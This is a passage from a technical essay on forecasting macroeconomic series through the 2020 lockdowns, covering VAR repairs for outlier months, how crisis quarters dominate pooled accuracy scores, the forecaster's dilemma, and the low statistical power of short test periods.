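where the scale $s_t$ equals 1 until February 2020. It takes separate estimated values $\bar s_0$, $\bar s_1$ and $\bar s_2$ in March, April and May, and $j$ months after March it is

$$s_{t^*+j} = 1 + (\bar s_2 - 1)\,\rho^{\,j-2}, \qquad j \ge 2,$$

where $t^*$ is March 2020. The excess over 1 thus shrinks by a constant fraction $1-\rho$ each month.

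If the scale $s_t$ were known, dividing both sides of the equation by it would make the shocks the same size in every month, and any standard method would work on the rescaled data. Since it is unknown, Lenza and Primiceri estimate it together with the other parameters. Their most likely values are about 17 for March 2020, 70 for April and 20 for May. Least squares on the rescaled data gives each month a weight of $1/s_t^2$, so April counts for about one five-thousandth of a normal month.

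This has almost the same effect on the coefficients as dropping the data, and Lenza and Primiceri found very similar results either way. In the AR(1) example, a scale of 20 in the rebound quarter gives a slope of 0.29. The quarter after the rebound also needs scaling, because its growth is ordinary but its predictor is +12.5%. A scale of 1 in that quarter would pull the slope down to 0.05, while a scale of 7 gives 0.26. The gradual decline in the scale therefore protects the coefficients as well as widening the forecast bands.

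The two repairs differ much more in their bands. A forecaster who drops the pandemic data in June 2020 estimates the size of shocks from calm months, so the bands suit a calm summer. Lenza and Primiceri had no data after May, so they relied on a prior centred on a 20% monthly decline in the excess over normal shock size. At that rate, shocks fall from 20 times their normal size in May to 16 times in June, 5 times in December and 2.3 times the following May. They argue that dropping the data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". To illustrate this, they forecast consumption and prices assuming that unemployment would follow private forecasters' consensus path, falling to 9% by the end of 2020. At short horizons, the model estimated only to February gave very narrow bands for consumption, and the scaled model gave much wider ones.

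That comparison shows that the bands differ, but not which were right, because the outcomes were not yet known. In the published article, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri (2022) write more cautiously that dropping the data "may underestimate uncertainty".

Schorfheide and Song later tried the scale factor in their own model, and their results support each side at different dates. Dropping the pandemic months seems to have made the bands too narrow in mid-2020. After July, unemployment fell faster than the 90% band from their pre-pandemic estimates allowed, which is consistent with Lenza and Primiceri's argument. By January and July 2021, the scaled model's bands looked unreasonably wide because the estimated scale declined too slowly. Its median forecasts remained close to those of the other methods and were slightly more accurate for GDP in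 January. There are too few forecast paths, and they overlap too much, to determine how wide the bands should have been.

Another limit of the scale factor is that it multiplies all the model's shocks by the same number, although prices moved much less than output in 2020. It also depends on knowing when the disturbance began, and Lenza and Primiceri note that a second wave might require more parameters.

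### Volatility that can spike and fall back

Models with stochastic volatility do not need to know the date. They let the size of the shocks change every month and estimate the changes from the data. In the usual version, the logarithm of each shock variance $\lambda_t$ follows a random walk:

$$\log \lambda_t = \log \lambda_{t-1} + e_t.$$

The model gives less weight to volatile months, much as the scale factor does. But it treats volatility as a random walk, whose best forecast is its present value, so it projects any jump in volatility forward indefinitely. Carriero and colleagues show this effect for US payroll growth. The estimated standard deviation of its shocks was below 10 percentage points at an annual rate in early 2020, rose to nearly 60 in April, and was still about 20 in estimates using data through September. At each date, the model's forecast bands were calculated as if the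 current level would persist.

Their remedy adds a multiplier $o_t$ that applies for one month only:

$$o_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p,\\ \text{a value between 2 and 20} & \text{with probability } p.\end{cases}$$

The size of a shock is the product of this multiplier, the persistent volatility $\sqrt{\lambda_t}$ and a standard normal variable. Each series has its own multiplier and its own probability $p$, which they estimate starting from a prior of one outlier every four years. Their preferred version starts from a prior of one large outlier every ten years and also has fat tails, so moderately large shocks occur more often than under a normal distribution. In this version, the total volatility of payroll growth jumped to about 90 in April 2020, but its persistent part never exceeded about 12. The model could therefore fit the collapse without forecasting years of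 similar volatility.

The central forecasts improved much less. With data to April 2020, the model with ordinary stochastic volatility gave a median forecast of −17.8% for annualized payroll growth in May, and the fat-tailed outlier version gave −20.1%. Both are far better than the constant-variance model's −136%, but they have the wrong sign.

Carriero and colleagues compared the models by the probability density each had assigned to the next month's data before it arrived. They summed the logarithms of these densities, so a difference of 2.3 between two models' totals means that one assigned ten times the density to the data as a whole. The table gives each model's total relative to that of ordinary stochastic volatility; higher is better.

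| Period | Outlier model | Outlier model with fat tails | Outliers treated as missing | Constant variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–2007 | −9.7 | −41.9 | −6.6 | −385.4 |
| 2008–2014 | 29.5 | 21.5 | −56.3 | −236.4 |
| March 2020 to February 2021 | 232.6 | 225.3 | −739.5 | −8,167.4 |
| July 2020 to February 2021 | −1.4 | 3.2 | −66.2 | −617.9 |

In the pandemic year, models with an outlier multiplier forecast much better than ordinary stochastic volatility models, but almost all of that advantage comes from March to June 2020. From July onwards the two forecast about equally well, and in the calm decades before 2008 the outlier models do somewhat worse.

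The column for outliers treated as missing is relevant to the dispute over dropped data. This method uses ordinary stochastic volatility and discards any observation that lies farther from its series' median than five times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. It makes no allowance for further outliers, so its bands are often narrow. It scored badly even after June 2020, by about 8 log points a month, which supports Lenza and Primiceri's warning. But the method discards single observations from single series, while Schorfheide and Song drop four entire months, so the result does not apply directly to their approach.

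One advantage of discarding the outliers is that forecasts no longer start from them, as Carriero and colleagues explain with an AR(1). The forecast $h$ periods ahead is $\phi^h y_t$, so an outlier in $y_t$ distorts the forecast even when the estimate of $\phi$ is perfect. After the euro area's 12.5% rebound, a slope of 0.3 implies growth of nearly 4% in the next quarter, but output fell that winter. Neither the scale factor nor the outlier multiplier changes this starting point. Treating the rebound as missing replaces it with the model's prediction from the other data, which brings the forecast close to average growth.

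The preferred outlier model also did reasonably well before the pandemic. For forecasts made from 1975 to 2017, its RMSE was close to that of the ordinary stochastic volatility model at most horizons. Its density forecasts, which give a probability for every possible outcome, were mostly a few percent more accurate one year ahead and up to 15% more accurate two years ahead. Carriero and colleagues did not average forecast errors over the pandemic because they judged the sample too short for meaningful inference.

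### Information from the virus and from earlier crises

All of these repairs reduce the influence of the extreme months without explaining them. The virus counts that Ng uses can explain part of what happened. She enters them as monthly growth, $v_t = \log(V_t/V_{t-1})$, where $V_t$ is the month's count. Recorded US cases rose from 16 in February 2020 to 196,830 in March and 876,304 in April, so $v_t$ was 9.4 in March and 1.5 in April. It stayed between −0.3 and 0.9 for the rest of the year. Case growth fits the economic data better than the number of cases does, because December 2020 had seven times as many new cases as April but no comparable slump.

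She then adds current and past values of $v_t$ to a VAR:

$$Y_t = \alpha + \delta\,1(t>T_0) + A(L)Y_{t-1} + \beta(L)v_t + B e_t,$$

where $T_0$ is February 2020, the terms $A(L)$ and $\beta(L)$ hold the coefficients on successive months, and $e_t$ contains the economic shocks. Because $v_t$ is zero before March 2020, the virus terms can absorb the pandemic's effects without altering how the model fits the earlier decades.

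Ng tested this on a VAR of the US unemployment rate and industrial production with six months of lags. In data to 2019, the effects of an unemployment shock built up for about eight months and then faded slowly. When she extended the sample to the end of 2020 without adding virus data, the estimated effects became larger and lost this shape. Adding the growth in cases restored the shape almost exactly. The estimated unemployment shock for April 2020 fell from 9.62 to 0.25, because case growth accounted for most of that month's change. A virus shock had much larger effects, but they faded sooner, and unemployment was back to normal after about a year.

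These results show that virus data can protect the coefficients, but not that they improve forecasts. Ng had only ten months in which $v_t$ was not zero, and March 2020 dominates them. The March value of $v_t$ can depend on an arbitrary choice. Recorded hospitalisations were zero in February, and because growth from zero is undefined, she set the February figure to one. This makes the March value 8.8, whereas a February figure of 100 would have made it 4.2. A forecaster who uses the method must also forecast the virus, and later waves may not have affected the economy in the same way as the first.

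*Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) describes earlier work in which Foroni, Marcellino and Stevanović adjusted pandemic forecasts by the errors the same models had made during the financial crisis of 2008–09. This reduced the errors for GDP in the largest advanced economies. Such an adjustment can help during the onset of a crisis, when re-estimation cannot, but it relies on two very different recessions producing similar errors.

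### Regression trees and other nonlinear models

An AR or a VAR applies the same coefficients after a small fall as after a huge one. A regression tree can separate the two cases because it sorts past observations by a series of yes-or-no conditions and gives each final group its own forecast.

Huber, Koop and colleagues (2020) show in *Nowcasting in a Pandemic using Non-Parametric Mixed Frequency VARs* how a regression tree isolates outliers. They first fitted a single tree to German data up to the end of 2019, with conditions on past GDP growth, industrial production and business surveys. When they added the first half of 2020, the new tree began with an extra condition, which was whether the previous month's growth in industrial production was below about −17%. The six pandemic months met this condition and went into their own branch. The rest of the tree did not change, whereas a linear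 model would have had to change the coefficients it uses in every month.

For their main results, Huber and colleagues nowcast GDP growth in Germany, France, Italy and Spain with a monthly VAR that adds up 250 small trees for each series. Up to 2019, the nowcasts were slightly better than those of a linear VAR, with some exceptions. The advantage grew substantially when they included the first two quarters of 2020. They attribute this gain mainly to the spread of the nowcasts, which widened quickly enough to make extreme outcomes more probable. The isolation of outliers in the German tree is therefore only part of the explanation. The larger advantage rests on a small test, two quarters in four countries hit by the same shock. Adding data on COVID-19 cases and Google data on people's movements sometimes improved accuracy.

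Goulet Coulombe and colleagues point out that many tree methods cannot predict values outside the range of their sample. A random forest, for example, averages the forecasts of many trees, and each of those forecasts is itself an average of past outcomes. No forest trained on data to 2019 could have forecast the collapse of the second quarter of 2020, whatever its inputs were. The same limit can also prevent absurd forecasts, such as the −136% for payrolls.

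A random forest can extrapolate if each group of observations gets its own small linear regression instead of an average. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues tested such a forest, along with other methods that can extrapolate, on 112 monthly UK series. These methods became highly competitive during the pandemic. Some versions of the forest predicted unprecedented values for hours worked without wrongly predicting collapses in employment and house prices.

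Isolating the lockdown observations also creates a problem when the next crisis comes. In the AR(1) example, a tree could put the fall and rebound in a separate branch and leave its forecasts for calm periods unchanged. But it would then forecast a 12.5% rebound after any later fall of similar size, even one caused by a banking crisis. A branch with one or six observations fits 2020 well but provides very little evidence about other crises.

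### The repairs on later data

Most of these studies date from 2020 to 2022, too early to cover much of the aftermath. *A Design Concept of Forecasting Software for Normalized Vector Autoregressions* (Shang, Wang and Woźniak, 2026) provides a later test, in which every estimation sample contains the lockdown quarters. Some of the VARs in the test have stochastic volatility, fat-tailed shocks or Lenza and Primiceri's scale factor.

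One form of stochastic volatility gave the best central and density forecasts, both one quarter and one year ahead. It sets the variance to $\sigma_t^2 = \exp(\omega h_t)$, where $h_t$ varies over time and $\omega$ determines how strongly the variance responds to it. Its prior allows values of $\omega$ near zero, so volatility stays almost constant unless the data show otherwise. The more common form uses a prior that rules out such values, and so builds in some change in volatility.

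This is some evidence that a general volatility model can handle the 2020 data without treating the pandemic specially. But each VAR has 410 constants and coefficients on past values, and is tested on at most 19 quarters. The test also begins after the collapse and the first rebound, so it measures how well each repair limits the lasting damage to a model, not how well the repair would have worked in the spring of 2020.

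## One average score or a separate score for each period

In a test period that includes 2020, one average score over all quarters mostly reflects the crisis. Separate averages for the calm and crisis periods are easier to interpret, but only if the choice of dates didn't favour one of the forecasts.

### The weights in a pooled score

Suppose that a test period of $P$ quarters consists of several sub-periods, with $P_k$ quarters in sub-period $k$. The pooled MSFE is the average of the sub-period MSFEs, weighted by length:

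$$\text{MSFE} = \sum_k \frac{P_k}{P}\,\text{MSFE}_k.$$

The relative MSFE has other weights. If $B_k$ is the benchmark's MSFE in sub-period $k$ and $r_k$ is the model's relative MSFE there, the pooled relative MSFE is

$$r = \sum_k w_k\, r_k, \qquad w_k = \frac{P_k B_k}{\sum_j P_j B_j}.$$

The weight $w_k$ is the sub-period's share of the benchmark's total squared error. A sub-period of two or three quarters can therefore determine the pooled result if the benchmark's errors in it were large enough.

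*Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy* (Siliverstovs, 2021) compares a factor model with the historical mean and also tests an AR(2). Siliverstovs counts three recessions: the second quarter of 2008 to the second quarter of 2009, the last quarter of 2011 to the first quarter of 2013, and the first three quarters of 2020. There are therefore 11 recession quarters before the pandemic and 3 during it. The table gives the MSFEs.

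| Quarters scored | Number | Historical mean | Factor model | AR(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansions | 45 | 0.066 | 0.088 | 0.080 |
| Recessions to 2019 | 11 | 2.146 | 0.577 | 1.959 |
| All quarters to 2019 | 56 | 0.474 | 0.184 | 0.449 |
| Recessions including 2020 | 14 | 24.482 | 9.030 | 75.365 |
| All quarters including 2020 | 59 | 5.859 | 2.209 | 17.944 |

Up to 2019, the factor model's MSFE relative to the historical mean was 1.33 in expansions and 0.27 in recessions. The 11 recession quarters made up 20% of the sample but 89% of the historical mean's squared error, so the pooled relative MSFE is 0.11 × 1.33 + 0.89 × 0.27, or 0.39. The 61% improvement therefore comes entirely from the recessions.

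Adding 2020 hardly changes the pooled relative MSFE, which moves from 0.39 to 0.38, but the ratio now depends mostly on the three quarters of 2020. Subtracting the older recessions from the totals gives an MSFE for those quarters of about 106 with the historical mean, the benchmark, and 40 with the factor model. The three quarters account for 92% of the benchmark's squared error, and the 45 expansion quarters account for less than 1%. Even if the factor model's MSFE in expansions had been ten times as large, its pooled relative MSFE would have been only 0.48.

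Up to 2019, the AR(2)'s pooled MSFE was 5% lower than the historical mean's. With 2020 included, it is three times the historical mean's. Siliverstovs explains that the AR(2) became explosive when he re-estimated it on data to the second quarter of 2020. It forecast growth of −17.8% for the third quarter, but GDP rose by 12.7% in his data. That one error accounts for about 88% of the AR(2)'s total squared error over nearly 15 years.

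He also compared two versions of the factor model. One used re-estimated coefficients in 2020, and the other kept the coefficients from the end of 2019. To one decimal place, their forecasts differed only in two quarters:

| Quarter | Actual growth | Re-estimated | Coefficients from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 Q2 | −11.8 | −4.8 | −3.7 |
| 2020 Q3 | 12.7 | 5.1 | 2.7 |

Over all 59 quarters, the re-estimated version's MSFE is about 31% lower, but the difference comes from two of them. A reader who saw only the pooled figure could easily assume that it reflects evidence from all 59.

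A running total of the loss differentials shows such cases without the need to choose dates. If one model is always slightly better, the total drifts steadily in one direction. In Siliverstovs's plot, the total moves in steps, and the largest are in the last quarter of 2008, the first quarter of 2009, and the second and third quarters of 2020. These steps are so large that the factor model's gains in the 2011–13 recession are barely visible on the same plot.

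Siliverstovs suggests a second plot, which adds the quarters in order of the size of their loss differential, expansions before recessions, and recalculates the relative MSFE each time. The relative MSFE starts above 1 and falls as each recession quarter is added, except for the first quarter of 2020. Adding that quarter raised the relative MSFE, even though the factor model's squared error was 14.7 against 16.9 for the historical mean. This follows from the formula for $r$, because the quarter's own ratio of 0.87 was below 1 but above the relative MSFE of the quarters already included.

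### The case for separate scores

In *The Bewildering Effects of COVID-19 and Other Recessions on Forecast Accuracy Measurements* (2021), Siliverstovs concludes that a reliable assessment must score recessions and expansions separately. For that to follow, four things need to be true:

1. A few crisis quarters determine the pooled score, and this is a fault.
2. Models rank differently in calm and in crisis.
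3. A forecaster can make use of the separate scores.
4. Sorting the quarters into groups does not itself favour a model.

A few quarters dominate the pooled score as a matter of arithmetic, but whether that is a fault depends on the user. Siliverstovs calls judgements based on the pooled score biased, but the score is a fair estimate of average squared error over a mixture of calm and crisis like the one in the test period. If large errors really are as much worse for the user as squaring makes them, they should dominate. On the figures up to 2019, using the factor model raises squared error by 0.022 in an expansion quarter and lowers it by 1.57 in a recession quarter. It therefore has the lower expected loss if recessions make up more than 1.4% of quarters, or about one quarter in 18 years. Siliverstovs remarks that without recessions nobody would consider the factor model. But the euro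 area did have recessions, and a finance ministry may want a forecasting model mainly for those.

One argument against a single average score is that the test period's mix of normal and crisis quarters may be a poor guide to the future. A pooled score for 2006 to 2020 weights a lockdown as if one happened about every 15 years, a weight few users would choose deliberately. A good relative score in a crisis is also weak evidence that the forecasts were useful. The factor model's relative MSFE for 2020 was 0.38, yet its forecasts missed the second-quarter fall by 7 points and the rebound by almost 8. The benchmark, the historical mean, was easy to beat that year, and Siliverstovs notes that decision-makers in a crisis would also use news and informal reports.

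There is strong evidence that the factor model forecasts better than the historical mean in recessions, but weaker evidence that it forecasts worse in expansions. In recessions up to 2019, the RMSE was 0.76 points for the factor model and 1.46 for the historical mean. In expansions, it was 0.30 for the factor model and 0.26 for the historical mean. A gap of 0.04 points could be chance, even over 45 quarters, although Siliverstovs cites earlier studies that also found simple benchmarks hard to beat in normal times.

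A forecaster can use separate scores to switch between models only if they know the current phase of the economy, and recession committees announce their dates too late for that. A forecaster who cannot identify the phase in time has to use the same model, or the same fixed combination of models, in calm and crisis, so the relevant score is some average over both.

Separate scores are still helpful in that case because, unlike a pooled score, they allow each user to choose the weights. Using the scores to 2019, someone who expects recessions in 10% of quarters can calculate 0.9 × 0.088 + 0.1 × 0.577 = 0.14 for the factor model and 0.9 × 0.066 + 0.1 × 2.146 = 0.27 for the historical mean. But each separate score is a fair comparison of the forecasts only if the method of sorting the periods favors neither forecast, and it often favors one.

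### Sorting quarters by their outcome

Suppose that growth is 0.4% in a normal quarter and −3.6% in a slump. Over 20 quarters, an indicator gives 8 warnings. A slump follows 2 of them, and no slump comes without a warning. A careful forecaster predicts average growth given the indicator, which is 0.4% without a warning and −0.6% with one. An alarmist always predicts −3.6%, and a complacent forecaster always predicts 0.4%. Their MSFEs are as follows.

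| Quarters scored | Number | Careful | Alarmist | Complacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 1.2 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Slumps | 2 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 16.0 |
| Normal quarters | 18 | 0.3 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Quarters with a warning | 8 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Quarters without a warning | 12 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |

The careful forecaster has the best overall score, but loses to the alarmist in slumps and to the complacent forecaster in normal quarters. If the quarters are grouped by whether there was a warning instead of by outcome, the careful forecaster wins in quarters with a warning and ties for first place in those without one.

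*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives this problem its name. If the public judges forecasters only after disasters, a forecaster does best by always predicting disaster. The paper simulates 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 2/3, where $\mu$ varies with mean 0 and variance 1/3. One forecaster knows $\mu$ and predicts it, while another deliberately predicts $\mu + 2.5$. Their MSFEs over all outcomes are 0.67 and 6.96, respectively. Over the largest 5% of outcomes, they are 2.12 and 1.61, so the wrong forecast appears better.

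The reversal happens because extreme outcomes are partly unpredictable. In this simulation, the best forecasts average only a third of the outcome that follows. The largest 5% of outcomes average about 2.1, so the best forecasts for them average about 0.7 and look far too low.

The problem shrinks as the series becomes more predictable. The exaggerated forecast has the lower squared error on the largest outcomes only if chance accounts for more than about 61% of the variance. Nowcasts made after the quarter has ended, like those of Siliverstovs, should therefore be less affected than forecasts made a year ahead.

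Reporting scores for both groups exposes the alarmist, who scores terribly in normal quarters. It doesn't fully solve the problem, because the careful forecaster in the example loses in both groups. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) also makes the point that separating forecasts by their outcomes is enough to bias the evaluation.

In the euro area results, the historical mean resembles the complacent forecaster, and the recession dates depend on what GDP did. When the factor model predicts a downturn, the forecast is therefore scored under recessions if the downturn comes and under expansions if it doesn't. Some of the model's 33% deficit in expansions may come from this sorting. Its lead in recessions is not the result of constant pessimism, because a permanent downward bias of 0.15 points would by itself have added 0.022 to the MSFE in expansions, which is the whole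 deficit.

Lerch and colleagues also found a reversal in real data, with forecasts of US growth from 1985 to mid-2011. These were density forecasts, so they used the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that growth will be at most $z$, and $y$ is the outcome, the score is

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(z) - 1(y \le z)\big)^2\,dz,$$

and lower is better. One quarter ahead, an AR with coefficients and volatility that change over time scored 0.292, against 0.330 for an AR with constant ones. In the roughly 10% of quarters with growth below 0.1%, the order reversed, narrowly one quarter ahead (0.659 against 0.654) and more clearly at a horizon of four quarters (0.970 against 0.870). For inflation, they scored only the quarters with the highest rates. All four models in the study then appeared to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than in the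 current quarter, which makes little sense.

Density forecasts can be scored with more emphasis on slumps, without selecting only the slump quarters, by placing a weight $w(z)$ inside the score's integral, for example 1 for growth rates below 0.1% and 0 above. Every quarter still counts, so a forecaster who gives a high probability to a slump that doesn't happen gets a worse score. With this weight, the AR with changing coefficients again scored best, by 0.052 to 0.062. Multiplying the ordinary score by a weight that depends on the outcome does not work, because it rewards forecasters for exaggerating the probability of the heavily weighted outcomes.

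The weighted score also has a weakness in short samples, because if few or no outcomes fall in the weighted range, the forecaster who gave that range the lowest probability scores best. Lerch and colleagues know of no obvious equivalent for point forecasts, which most studies of the lockdowns compare.

### Searching for a favourable date

Moving the end date of the crisis period by one quarter can reverse a ranking. Over the first two quarters of 2020, the AR(2)'s MSFE is roughly a third lower than the historical mean's. When the third quarter is included, the AR(2)'s MSFE is more than three times the historical mean's. A researcher who knew both results could choose dates that favor either model.

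Formal tests can mislead if the researcher chooses the test period after seeing the results. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, compare a simple model with a larger one that adds predictors assumed to be worthless. A test at the 5% level should favour the larger model 5% of the time. If the researcher can start the test period anywhere between 10% and 90% of the way through the sample and report the most favourable result, the test favours the larger model about 15% of the time with one extra predictor and nearly 22% with five. Restricting the start to between 80% and 90% of the way through still gives a rate above 10%.

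A false improvement tends to look largest when the test period starts late and is therefore short. A real improvement is easier to detect over a long test period that starts early. A striking result from a short, recent period thus deserves particular suspicion if the researcher could have chosen a different period.

Hansen and Timmermann correct for searching over starting dates by requiring a lower p-value. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value over all starting dates must be below about 1.3% to count as significant at the 5% level. They apply this correction to forecasts of US inflation, adding four factors from 131 economic series to an AR(2). The factors seemed to help for several starting dates after 1979, but the smallest p-value, about 2%, was not significant at the 5% level after the correction.

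Rossi and Inoue (2012), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, address a related choice, the number of observations in the estimation window. Studies of exchange rates alone have used windows from 42 quarters to 216 months. Here too, researchers can report the window that worked best, and a researcher who tries only one window can miss predictive ability that a different one would have revealed. Rossi and Inoue calculate the test statistic for every window size in a range and use either its largest value or its average, with critical values that account for trying many windows.

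These corrections don't cover a lockdown that lasts only a few quarters. Rossi and Inoue recommend excluding windows shorter than 15% or longer than 85% of the sample, so with 59 quarters a window needs at least nine forecasts. Both methods also vary a single dividing point, whereas a crisis period has a start and an end. If the crisis can start in either of the first two quarters of 2020 and end in any quarter from the second of 2020 to the last of 2021, there are 14 possible crisis periods. The practical safeguard is to take the dates from an outside source before calculating any scores, and to show whether the ranking changes under other reasonable dates.

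### Splits known in advance

Taking the dates from an outside source prevents a search for favorable ones, but it does not avoid the forecaster's dilemma, because recession committees also choose their dates by looking at what happened. To avoid the dilemma, the forecaster must know which group a quarter belongs to when making the forecast. Whether a rule meets this condition can depend on the forecast horizon.

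| Rule for sorting quarters | Known for a nowcast just after the quarter? | Known for a forecast a year ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Latest published GDP growth was negative | Yes | Yes |
| The model's own forecast is negative | Yes | Yes |
| Lockdown rules were strict during the quarter | Yes | No |
| A committee dates the quarter to a recession | Usually not | No |
| Growth or the forecast error was extreme | No | No |

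Lerch and colleagues show that sorting by the forecast itself is safe. If a forecast is the best possible given what the forecaster knows, outcomes will on average equal the forecast in every such group. Sorting by the size of the forecast errors, as *Sparse Tree-Based Aggregation for Time Series Regressions* does to find its crisis quarters, is the least safe way to sort.

Grouping quarters by a rule known in advance makes the comparison fairer, but surprises end up in the calm group. The factor model's nowcast for the first quarter of 2020 was growth of 0.1%, so a rule based on that nowcast would have classed the quarter as normal. GDP actually fell 3.7%. Moving this quarter to the expansions would raise the MSFE there from 0.088 to 0.41 for the factor model and from 0.066 to 0.43 for the historical mean, making the factor model slightly more accurate in that group.

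Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, built a formal test on such information. The usual hypothesis of equal accuracy is that the loss differential averages zero over all periods, $E[d_{t+1}] = 0$. Theirs is

$$E[d_{t+1} \mid \mathcal{F}_t] = 0,$$

where $\mathcal{F}_t$ is everything known at time $t$. Under this hypothesis, nobody can predict which forecast will do better next time. Two models can be equally accurate on average and still fail it, if one is reliably better after a warning and the other is better without one.

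To apply the test, the researcher chooses a list of variables $h_t$ known at time $t$, and checks whether the products $h_t d_{t+1}$ average zero. Giacomini and White suggest business cycle indicators for this purpose. If $h_t$ simply sorts the quarters into groups, the test statistic for forecasts one period ahead reduces to

$$T = \sum_k P_k\,\frac{\bar d_k^{\,2}}{m_k},$$

where $\bar d_k$ is the average loss differential in group $k$ and $m_k$ is the average of its square. In a long test period, $T$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are groups. With two groups, the test rejects at the 5% level if $T$ exceeds 5.99.

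A short crisis can add only a little to $T$. Since $m_k$ is never smaller than $\bar d_k^{\,2}$, a group of three quarters adds at most 3, however large the model's advantage in it. A group with noisy differentials adds much less. In the example with warnings, the careful forecaster's squared error is 7 lower than the complacent forecaster's in two of the 8 quarters with a warning and 1 higher in the other six. The average differential is −1 and the average square is 13, so this group adds 8/13, or about 0.6. The other group adds nothing because both forecasts are identical there. Testing the warning group alone requires a value above 3.84, which the same pattern would reach only with about 50 warnings, or 125 quarters in all.

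If the test rejects, the researcher can also use $h_t$ to choose a forecast, by regressing past loss differentials on it and predicting which forecast will have the smaller loss next time. When the quarters are grouped, this means choosing the forecast that did better in earlier quarters of the same kind as the current one. The published version, *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (2006), presents this as a way to adapt the choice to current economic conditions. *Statistical tests for equal predictive ability across multiple forecasting methods* (Borup and Thyrsgaard, 2017) extends the approach to more than two forecasts.

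The test compares whole forecasting methods, including how the forecaster estimates the parameters, so the two versions of Siliverstovs's factor model would count as different methods. The theory requires an estimation sample of limited length, such as a rolling one, so it doesn't cover his expanding sample. The test can miss a real difference if the list of indicators in $h_t$ omits the relevant one, and including many irrelevant indicators makes a difference harder to detect.

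*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* raises a more basic objection. It argues that the hypothesis cannot be true when forecasters use rolling samples, and often fails even when there are no parameters to estimate. A result in Giacomini and White's paper suggests why. Under squared loss, two different forecasts have equal conditional accuracy only if the best possible forecast is halfway between them. With rolling samples, both forecasts change every period as old data drop out, so it seems unlikely that their midpoint would equal the best forecast every time. Researchers can still test the weaker hypothesis that the average loss differential is zero within each group, but the formula for $T$ assumes that successive loss differentials are uncorrelated, which this hypothesis does not guarantee.

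## How much a short test period can show

A researcher who takes the dates of the lockdowns from an outside source still has only three to eight quarters to score. Chance can produce even a very large difference in accuracy over so few quarters. In the invented euro area example, the model's MSFE over four quarters was less than a tenth of the benchmark's. The four loss differentials average −69.9, with a standard deviation of 74. The standard error is therefore 37 (74 divided by the square root of four), and the average is 1.9 standard errors below zero. The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 1.96 standard errors in a long test period but 3.18 with four observations, so the difference is not significant.

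### The standard error of an average loss differential

Suppose that every $d_t$ has the same mean and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The variance of the average over $P$ forecasts is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{s=1}^{P}\sum_{t=1}^{P}\operatorname{Cov}(d_s, d_t).$$

The sum contains $P$ terms in which $s=t$, and each equals $\sigma^2$. If the loss differentials are uncorrelated over time, all the other terms are zero. The variance is then $\sigma^2/P$ and the standard error is $\sigma/\sqrt{P}$, so halving the standard error takes four times as many forecasts.

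Let $\delta$ be the better model's expected advantage divided by $\sigma$. If $\bar d$ is roughly normal, the better model gets the better score with probability $\Phi(\delta\sqrt{P})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. The table assumes $\delta = 0.2$. Power is the chance that a two-sided test at the 5% level detects the difference.

| Forecasts scored ($P$) | Standard error, in units of $\sigma$ | Better model ranks first | Power |
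|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 64% | 6% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 69% | 8% |
| 36 | 0.17 | 88% | 22% |
| 120 | 0.09 | 99% | 59% |

With a test period of three quarters, the ranking is right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A formal test on so few quarters detects the difference in accuracy barely more often than it would give a false positive.

For 80% power, $\delta\sqrt{P}$ must equal 1.96 + 0.84, or about 2.8. With $\delta = 0.2$, this gives $P = (2.8/0.2)^2$, or about 196 independent forecasts. That is about 16 years of monthly data or 49 years of quarterly data. Adding calm years to the test period does not help if the model is better only during a short crisis. Iacone and colleagues found in simulations that the Diebold-Mariano test has no effective power against a very brief difference in accuracy.

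Actual power in the shortest test periods is probably even lower, because the calculation treats $\sigma$ as known. A researcher with six losses has to estimate $\sigma$ from them. Fixed-smoothing tests allow for the error in this estimate but have somewhat less power. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) provides software to plot this trade-off.

Low power also makes the significant results misleading. With six forecasts, the average loss differential must be at least 0.8 standard deviations from zero to be significant, which is four times the true advantage in the table. Anyone who reads only the significant results will therefore greatly overestimate the better model's advantage. About 9% of the significant results favour the worse model.

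Statisticians sometimes call a significant result in the wrong direction a type III error. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) found many such errors in test periods of up to two years, even though its forecasts could be scored every trading day. The forecasts were of extreme financial losses, such as the loss a bank should exceed on only 1% of days. Two years contain about 500 trading days, but losses should exceed a correct 1% forecast on only about five of them. The study concludes that reliable comparisons at such levels need several years of data.

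### How large the advantage is in practice

An advantage of 0.2 standard deviations may sound small, but it can correspond to a gain in accuracy that most forecasters would welcome. How large a gain depends on how closely the two models' errors move together. Let $c$ be the correlation between the errors, and suppose that they are normal with mean zero. If the benchmark's MSFE is 1 and the model's is $r$, the variance of the loss differential is

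$$\sigma^2 = 2 + 2r^2 - 4c^2 r,$$

and the expected advantage is $1-r$. When both models miss the same surprises, $c$ is high and most of the noise cancels in the difference. With $c = 0.9$, an advantage of 0.2 standard deviations means a relative MSFE of about 0.83. In other words, it takes about 196 forecasts to detect a 17% reduction in squared error reliably.

The next table repeats the calculation for other gains. The entries are the approximate numbers of independent forecasts needed for 80% power.

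| True relative MSFE | Error correlation 0.5 | Error correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,100 | 550 |
| 0.8 | 490 | 135 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 62 |

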